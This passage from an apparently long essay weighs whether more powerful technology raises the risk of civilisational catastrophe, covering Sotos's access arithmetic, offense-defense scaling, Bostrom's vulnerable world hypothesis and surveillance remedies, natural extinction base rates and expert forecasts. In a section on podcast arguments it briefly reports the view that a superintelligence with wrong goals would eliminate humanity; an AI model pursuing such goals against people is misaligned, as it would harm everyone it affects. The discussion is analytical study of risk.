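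Competition can make it risky to hold back a dangerous technology, because a rival may develop it first. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later, and by 1955 both countries had tested one. Bill Joy expected commercial rivalry to discourage caution about newer technologies too. But he also described how Oppenheimer had argued for continuing work on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered, even though the project had begun as a race against Germany. Joy put this down to momentum. If he was right, ending a race would not always restore caution.

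These sources of danger can vary independently. Nuclear weapons brought enormous harm, worldwide effects and very short warning times, but only a few leaders could order their use. Computer viruses have been available to almost anyone and can spread in minutes, but so far the harm from each has been limited. The remedies differ too. Laboratories can restrict access to dangerous DNA by checking who orders it, but these checks do not allow more time to respond to an outbreak. A treaty between two governments might end a race without stopping a lone attacker.

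### The arithmetic of access

Access is the easiest of the five to express in numbers. The physician John Sotos built a simple model of it to explore why astronomers have found no other civilisations. In Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is:

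1 − (1 − P)^E

If each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance (P) of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on how many people have that ability (E). With ten people, it is 0.001%. With 100,000, it is about 9.5%, although no individual is more dangerous. (It is slightly below 10% because two people might act in the same year.) A catastrophe becomes as likely as not after roughly 0.7/(E × P) years, which is about 70,000 years with ten people and seven years with 100,000.

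To estimate E for a future biological weapon, Sotos counted the scientists who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. If each of that many people had even a one in 26 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, one would be as likely as not within a century. The model applies only once such a weapon exists. Bostrom addresses whether one will ever be invented by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn.

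The count of scientists is probably much too high. Sotos says the basic designs of nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet he puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A person counts only if they can obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. By that standard, publishing five papers on genetics is weak evidence that someone could end civilisation, and Joy was wrong to suggest that knowledge is always enough. A self-spreading virus would make delivery easier, but someone would still have to make one that works.

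Estimates of the danger also depend on whether they measure extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Sotos describes an earlier model by Joshua Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity. In this model, humanity takes 8,000 years on average to go extinct, but civilisation collapses immediately, because people would release about a thousand such diseases in the first year and nearly everyone would die. The average is long because the few survivors would rarely include another attacker.

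### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats P as the chance that a person succeeds, but it is much easier to imagine the chance that someone tries. Suppose each of 100,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year. Police detect nine-tenths of the attempts in time, nine-tenths of the remaining weapons fail, and doctors contain half of the outbreaks that follow. The chance of catastrophe is then:

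100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The yearly chance is then 0.05% instead of 9.5%. The fractions are invented, but they show that detection, failure and defence matter as much as the number of capable people. Wider access could cancel these protections. If 20 million people had the ability, the yearly chance would be back to about 9.5%.

In Sotos's model, the weapon always works and near misses don't change anyone's behaviour. In reality, a failed attack would probably lead governments to tighten controls, which would reduce later attempts, though other attackers might also learn from the failure.

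Finally, people do not act independently. A war, an ideology or a popular set of instructions could prompt many of them in the same year. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would try, while in the tenth each person's chance is one in 100,000. Each person's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of the 100,000 acts is 63% in a bad year and zero in the others. This averages 6.3% a year, which is lower than if they acted independently. But two or more people would act in 2.6% of years, compared with 0.5% if they acted independently. Shared causes therefore make years with any attack rarer but years with several attacks more common, which is worse if hospitals and vaccine factories can handle only one outbreak at a time.

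### The objection that power also protects

Technology also improves protection, which was held fixed in the arithmetic so far while access grew. In 1980, the year von Neumann had in mind, the World Health Organization declared that vaccination had eradicated smallpox. Health workers could deliver the vaccine everywhere because of the same worldwide reach that can spread harm. Satellites give people days of warning before a cyclone. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that pass near the earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

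These examples show that more powerful technology brings more danger only if the ability to do harm grows faster than the ability to protect against it. Von Neumann observed that useful and harmful techniques lie close together, but this doesn't show that harm is growing faster than protection, since it could be equally true in a world that was becoming safer.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, offers a way to state the premise exactly. It defines R as the effect of one more unit of attacking effort divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive effort. If attacking effort rises by a small amount Δa and defensive effort by Δd, insecurity increases when:

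R × Δa > Δd

If R is 0.5, a unit of defence does twice as much as a unit of attack, but danger still grows if attacking effort rises by more than twice as much as defensive effort. In the paper's model, R also rises as defenders invest more, because attackers then gain more from eroding those defences. A defender's early advantage may therefore not last.

When attackers and defenders both invest more, either side can benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, growing investment helped the attacker while investment was low and the defender once it was high. This can happen with software because the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw in a program. As both search more, the attacker at first finds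 more flaws it can use, but eventually the defender has found most of them too.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | about 1 |

On this model, better tools for finding flaws therefore make the program less safe at first and then much safer, so an increase in danger need not continue. But the program becomes safer only if defenders use the tools and repair the flaws they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that leading technology companies will probably invest in defence, while organisations that lag behind may remain exposed. A small hospital, for example, could become less safe even as a large software company becomes safer.

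Biology looks worse for defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, which multiply in the meantime, and that many viruses still have no cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable predictor of protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more tentative. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that work on AI defences may also speed up attacks. However, masks, clean air and early detection can slow the spread of a disease that nobody knows how to treat.

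The amount of harm also determines how good a defence must be. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke's view that local defences might let through only a few per cent of ballistic missiles, but that a shield over a whole country was nonsense. If a defence stopped 98% of an attack with 10,000 warheads, 200 would still arrive, which would be a catastrophe. The same success rate would be excellent against burglars, because each one who got through would do far less harm.

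Natural hazards such as asteroids are easier to protect against because they don't adapt to our defenses. But this protection can offset only a limited amount of new danger. Humans survived for about 300,000 years without tracking asteroids, so the yearly risk from them must already have been small. Eliminating it would offset only a small increase in the risk from weapons or accidents. Vaccines and disease monitoring matter more here because they work against both natural and engineered diseases.

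Harm is most likely to outpace protection where an attack spreads by itself, a defence takes months to prepare, and a single failure does irreversible damage. An engineered pandemic could meet all three conditions. Most software attacks don't meet the third, since a company can usually restore its systems from a backup.

### How often people use this argument about AI

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak studied how guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast argued about AI. They used two language models to break down what each guest said into chains of reasoning, and a third to combine the results. The current version of the study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and compares 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk with 87 optimistic ones.

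Some pessimists argue that technology grows faster than human wisdom, a contrast Carl Sagan also drew, and that powerful tools reach people who cannot use them safely, making accidents and abuse more likely. This general power-risk argument was the second most common among the pessimists, with 11 chains from 10 speakers. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity.

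More specific versions were rarer. In four chains, three speakers argued that a failing AI does more damage the more capable it is. Three chains, from three speakers, were about malicious people gaining access to destructive abilities. Nine speakers argued that AI was advancing faster than safety measures, which is close to the concern about having too little time. None of the 32 pessimistic lines of reasoning in the study includes a race between developers as a step, although von Neumann and Joy both thought rivalry was central.

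Five speakers objected, in six chains, that advanced AI would help protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

These counts measure how people argue and can't settle who is right. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and language models sorted the arguments, so small differences between the counts mean little. The broader finding about what the two sides disagree on is more useful. Disagreements about causes made up 40% of the basic disagreements over existential risk, compared with the 29% that Truong and colleagues expected from how often speakers made causal claims. Disagreements about facts made up only 19%, half the expected share.

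The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about the danger from AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can develop countermeasures along the way and well-behaved AI systems can help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy answers that attackers need to find only one weakness, and that people cannot learn from a failure that nobody survives.

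## Will continued invention produce a technology that destroys civilization by default?

Yampolskiy's worry about failures that nobody survives applies to technology in general, not only to AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether continued invention will eventually produce a technology that devastates civilization unless the world changes a great deal first.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If they draw one, they cannot put it back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

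The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more precisely: if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, though still well short of an existential catastrophe.

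This condition consists of three features of the present world:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

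Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of black ball

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are very difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which they needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

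In that world, Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and that would have spread the secret. Even if the American government had closed every physics department, some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people who kept the forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build another one.

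"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a technology that makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. As in Sotos's model, the danger comes from many people having access to the technology, but no one person has to be able to end civilization. Several hundred people acting separately could end it by each destroying a city. An attack that does more harm can be harder to carry out and still threaten civilization. If a small team needed a year to make one crude bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

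Other black balls would give ordinary leaders an incentive to act destructively. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to have enough nuclear weapons left after a surprise attack to strike back, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that attacked first would destroy the other and suffer fairly little damage itself. Each government might then attack only because it feared that the other was about to. He thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could be a real example, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

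In his "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom supposes that the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions expected to warm the world by about 3°C would have warmed it by 15 or 20°C. No individual could cause the devastation alone, but every driver and factory owner would add a negligible amount to the warming and have a reason to continue. Bostrom suspects that many people would do such damage for a very small gain. If an action saved each person 1% of their income, and civilization collapsed once half of humanity took it, he thinks half of humanity might well do so.

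The last kind of black ball destroys civilization by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing to the explosion. A decade earlier, physicists had relied on calculations to rule out that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. But the atomic bomb is an imperfect example, because fear of a German bomb might have made its builders accept a known risk. In a purely accidental case, even a well-coordinated world would choose to use the technology, wrongly believing it safe.

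He therefore prefers the example of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. A physics experiment that created one could destroy the planet. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but a hidden mistake in their analysis may be more likely than the event itself. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls objecting in 2000 to assessments that treated a small enough probability as proof of safety. If physicists can show only that the chance of destroying the Earth is below one in 50,000, the expected number of deaths among people now alive could still be as high as about 100,000. Kent also warns against letting every tiny chance of an enormous disaster dictate what people do. The true chance may be far below the upper limit that physicists can establish.

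### The urn as a probability model

Suppose that one invention in a thousand is fatal and that the draws are independent. The risk then compounds from draw to draw, as a constant hazard rate does from century to century, and the chance of surviving a thousand draws is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If one invention in a thousand is fatal, civilization has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand inventions. If one in a million is fatal, the chance is about 99.9%. Civilization's chance of survival therefore depends mostly on the fraction of inventions that are fatal, which nobody knows.

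In this model, risk depends on the number of inventions, not the number of years. If people made a century's worth of inventions in a decade, they would run a century's worth of risk in that decade, even though no single invention was more dangerous than before. The basic urn model therefore gives only limited support to the claim that more powerful technology brings greater risk. For each new invention to be more dangerous than the last, black balls would have to be more common deeper in the urn, among technologies that people can reach only after mastering others.

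Real inventions are not independent. Bostrom suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. Such links can make survival more likely. Suppose the thousand inventions come in a hundred families of ten, and each family has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being entirely fatal and is otherwise harmless. On average, one invention in a thousand is still fatal. But people now run the risk only a hundred times, so their chance of survival is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

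Bostrom also allows that the balls may have textures that give clues to their colour before they are drawn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković says he thinks this possibility deserves far more attention. He proposes mapping the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that the map need not be complete, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together.

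Mapping dangerous inventions in advance is harder than finding faults in a machine, because a mechanic works on an existing design and has seen its faults before. Nobody studying quantum mechanics in the 1920s could have listed the weapons and computers that would follow from it. A map would also help anyone who wanted to make the inventions, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information. Mapping is most promising for technologies only a few steps away, where the clues are good and governments can limit who sees the results.

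Societies can sometimes stop using a technology even though they can't uninvent it. Chemists still know how to make chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol. This worked because a limited number of companies made the gases and could switch to substitutes. If anyone with a battery could have made a nuclear weapon, a ban would have needed all of those people to comply.

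Earlier inventions can also protect against later ones. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford a defence against it, so how dangerous an invention is depends partly on what people have already invented. If existing technology neutralised half of all fatal inventions in time, the fatal share would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the chance of surviving a thousand inventions would rise from 37% to 61%.

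*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest for criticism of effective altruism, bases its main argument on such "antidotes". Vaccines or better protective equipment could neutralise an engineered disease, for example, and greater wealth makes every defence more affordable. The essay argues that if each black ball has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because the danger and its antidote may then come out together.

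This is correct, but the benefit can be small. If an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in about 9% of cases, and the chance that the black ball comes first falls only to about 45%. An antidote also has to be deployed after it is invented. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to use a new disease only once, in one place.

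The assumption that every black ball has an antidote is also weakly supported. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* estimates that there is no more than about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, and infers that there must be enough antidotes for all the black ones. But a large number of harmless inventions is no evidence that any of them protects against a particular danger, such as a pandemic.

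### Can anyone estimate how many balls are black?

Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, examined how to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity if the hypothesis is correct. Any such estimate must account for the fact that people have drawn no black balls, so there is no frequency to extrapolate.

*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a forum post, tries to get round this with Laplace's law of succession, an eighteenth-century rule for estimating the chance of something from a short record. The rule starts by treating every possible fraction of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. After n safe draws, it puts the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is:

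m / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 safe draws, the chance that the next is fatal is about 0.1%. Each further safe draw is evidence that black balls are rare, so it lowers that chance slightly. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50%.

*A toy model for technological existential risk* says that draws are hard to count, but that the choice of unit probably doesn't matter much. This is right if changing the unit only divides the same effort into smaller pieces, because n and m then grow by the same factor. But the choice between counting years and counting research matters a great deal. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so if each century is one draw, the chance of a black ball in the next century is about 0.03%. If draws are measured by research instead, and the next century brings as much research as all of history so far, the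 chance is about 50%.

The result also depends on the starting assumption. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to very small and very large fractions, lowers the 50% to about 29%. Laplace's rule therefore cannot settle how dangerous invention is, but it does show that a long safe record is less reassuring when most of the research is still to come. The record may also mislead because people can look back only on histories that somebody survived.

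Another approach is to ask forecasters about a specific technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives yearly estimates for genetically engineered pandemics during a future period of heightened danger. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance of one that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.0129% a year. Experts in the field put it at 0.0897%. If those rates lasted a century, the total chance would be about 1.3% by the superforecasters' estimate and 8.6% by the experts'.

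Both figures are alarming for an event that would kill over 800 million people, but neither is close to "extremely likely". They don't directly test Bostrom's hypothesis, which has no deadline and covers every technology. The two groups disagree far more about extinction. The experts' yearly figure of 0.0228% is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.0002%, which suggests that neither group has much evidence to work from.

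The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says people often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he has yet to see a data series that shows this for any of them. The lack of such a series is good evidence against a steady rise in damage, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump like the one "easy nukes" would have caused. No one in 1932 could have learned from records of past explosions how hard an atomic bomb would be to build.

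This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, statistics cannot settle the matter until people draw a black ball or empty the urn. The wording adds to the difficulty, because if a dangerous technology appears and civilization survives, a defender can always reply that the world had "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic condition, perhaps through treaties and better policing.

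Bostrom answers that the concept is useful even if nobody can test it, because it helps people notice possibilities they would otherwise overlook. This is a fair defence of the four types, since people can check each new technology against them. It does not justify an expensive policy, which would need some estimate of how likely a black ball is.

### What would protect a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four general ways to survive a black ball and finds little promise in the first two. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but if attack remains easier than defence, this only delays the danger.

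People could also try to change human motives so that fewer people want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The number could be one, ten, or ten thousand. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering four factors of ten, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent the destruction in only about 7.5% of cases. In the rest, either enough attackers would remain or there were too few to begin with.

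That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extremely reliable policing might involve. Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

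Domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking one another, and he thinks it could make war more likely. For "safe first strike" and "worse global warming", the world would need a way to make states cooperate. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe this as a world order with a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant superpower or a very robust system of cooperation between states. They do not say which would be best. Some dangers would require both surveillance and a way to make states cooperate. If one person anywhere could release a disease that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

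Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, stronger policing and global governance would protect against many black balls, and that this counts in their favour roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is. He calls this a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not judge the overall balance. Critics often misread him as recommending that we build the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, for instance, takes him to claim that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires watching everyone on Earth.

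Bostrom is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In his paper's summary, he writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but he gives the conditions only later. He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament. A dangerous method in biology could spread online within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he admits that this could make tyranny easier.

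### Whether the remedy is more dangerous than the disease

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would increase existential risk, so even someone who cares only about that risk should oppose one. States have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and it might block useful inventions because they could create rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, two of the technologies it was supposed to control.

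The historical cases have limits as evidence. Conquest was possible because the world had many competing states, so the Mongols are also an argument for global governance. But the Khmer Rouge killed people within their own borders, and a world government would leave its victims nowhere to flee and no foreign army to stop it. (Vietnam's invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's rule in 1979.)

Ćirković adds that repression may create the people surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how people become terrorists. Still, the arithmetic that makes shrinking the apocalyptic residual disappointing also applies to enlarging it. If repression made the residual ten times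 as large, the increase would change the outcome in about a quarter of cases.

A government may also have the power to solve a problem and choose not to. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of subsidies for fossil fuels and farming, which many states keep despite the damage because the recipients are well organised. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to "safe first strike" becomes trivial, since the authority can forbid every state to use the weapon. But most of the difficulty is in making global governance effective, which requires an authority that wants to prevent the disaster and does not cause one of its own.

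Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He writes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress, and that either remedy could make civilization more vulnerable. He replies that surveillance may come anyway, and that a careful system built by well-meaning people in calm times could prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build after an attack. The careful system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and reveal only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

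Resolving the dispute requires probabilities that neither side provides. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hypothesis is true, and that surveillance would prevent devastation in half of those cases. Surveillance would reduce the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points. If the system had more than a 10% chance of causing an equally bad disaster that would not have happened otherwise, it would do more harm than good. It would also pose this danger whether or not the hypothesis was true.

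The two disasters are not necessarily equally bad. Civilization could recover from the loss of 15% of its people, but a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might last for ever and so be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the very long term should therefore demand much stronger evidence than Bostrom's measure of devastation suggests before accepting the panopticon. The case for the panopticon is stronger if the likely black ball would kill everyone. Bostrom's definition of technology also includes ideologies and ways of organising society, so a method of permanent, total control could itself be a black ball.

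There is less disagreement about smaller measures. Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest starting with stronger checks on biological research, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without a global state, and cites the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible black balls and may work only for a time. But they do far less harm if the urn contains no black balls, and governments can abandon them if they fail.

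## Has danger in fact risen with technological power?

Arguments about mechanisms and urns show how danger could rise with technology, but not whether it has. To find out, we need to compare the danger people face now with what their ancestors faced. The ancestors' danger is easier to measure because humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and new diseases long enough to leave a record.

### The danger from nature

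Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be, given that humans are still here. They could have listed the known hazards and added up the chances, but any list might leave out a hazard that nobody has discovered. Instead they used the length of human survival, which covers every natural cause at once. If the hazard rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

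e^(−μt)

Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 20,000 a year, humans would have had a chance of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, of lasting that long, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated a level of risk as unlikely if it gave humans only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving as long as they have, and practically ruled it out if the chance was one in a million.

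| Record of survival | Yearly risk is likely below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years, counting older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The most striking figure, 1 in 870,000, combines the longest record with the looser standard. That record covers the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier species such as *Homo erectus*. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, so its record tends to understate the risk to a single species. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, which is slightly higher than 1 in 870,000. Even the most cautious limit in the table implies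 less than a 1% chance of natural extinction per century.

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. They also cover only dangers that have not grown. A disease that jumps from animals to people is natural, but airliners can now carry it around the world in a day.

### Why survivors always find a safe record

However dangerous the past was, anyone alive to study it will find a record without human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect an "anthropic shadow", and it seems to make estimates of extinction risk based on that record worthless.

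The size of this selection effect depends on how people became able to study their past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this as a step that early humans had to take, such as developing language or science. Suppose the step happens by chance, after a million years on average, while extinction typically comes within a thousand. Very few species would take the step before going extinct, and those that did would look back on a record of only about a thousand years. Humans look back on 200,000 years, which is evidence against such a high risk even after allowing for the selection effect. In this model, correcting for the effect at most doubles the limits on extinction risk, and it raises the strictest limit by only about 20%.

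The record of human survival is useless as evidence about risk only if developing science takes an almost fixed time. If no species could do it in less than 195,000 years, every scientist would find a long record, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only modest support, because making art is very different from dating fossils. The fossils of other species are better evidence, because their survival has little to do with whether humans exist to study them. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

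The same method gives a much weaker answer for human technology because the record is short. About 81 years have passed since the last nuclear attack. By the looser standard in the table, the yearly chance of another is therefore unlikely to be above about 1 in 35. A yearly chance of 2% meets that standard, but it would leave only a 13% chance of getting through a century without a nuclear attack.

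Selection hardly affects this record. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave four billion people who knew it had happened, so the absence of any such memory is real evidence. The upper limit on the annual risk of human extinction since 1945 is equally weak, at 1 in 35, and the selection objection also applies to it. Survival so far therefore can't settle whether technology has made extinction more likely, and people who want to put a number on the risk have had to rely on judgement.

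### What experts and forecasters believe

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed most of this to AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). He gave nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each, and all natural causes together about one in ten thousand. He presented the numbers as his own degrees of belief and warned that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

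Twelve years earlier, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried about catastrophes than other experts are, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to be wary of the results. Respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. By 2020 expert concern had shifted, and Ord's list had no separate entry for nanotechnology, although nobody had shown that such weapons were impossible.

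The limit on natural risk, one in 870,000 a year, is about one in 8,700 a century, so Ord's one in six is roughly 1,450 times higher. That ratio is no more reliable than Ord's figure, which is one philosopher's opinion, while the natural limit is based on two million years of survival.

The largest attempt to improve on such opinions was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part over four months, and the rules rewarded them for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate as well as for their own accuracy. The organisers recruited experts on the various risks and superforecasters, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results:

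| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the experts and superforecasters were supposed to talk until they converged on good predictions, but they did not converge. Their forecasts differed much more for extinction than for catastrophe, because they also disagreed about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. Judging by the medians, experts thought about three catastrophes in ten would end in extinction, while superforecasters thought only about one in nine would. There is good reason to expect survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to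 sustain themselves or have children.

Even the superforecasters' 1% is probably higher than the natural risk. If the natural hazard rate for *Homo sapiens* is below 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes contribute less than 0.1% between the tournament and 2100, so human activity would have to account for at least nine-tenths of the 1%. But under the more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, natural causes could account for more than half of it. The superforecasters' estimate therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people are now more dangerous to themselves than nature is.

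Neither group will learn before 2100 whether it was right, but their records on AI can be checked sooner. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

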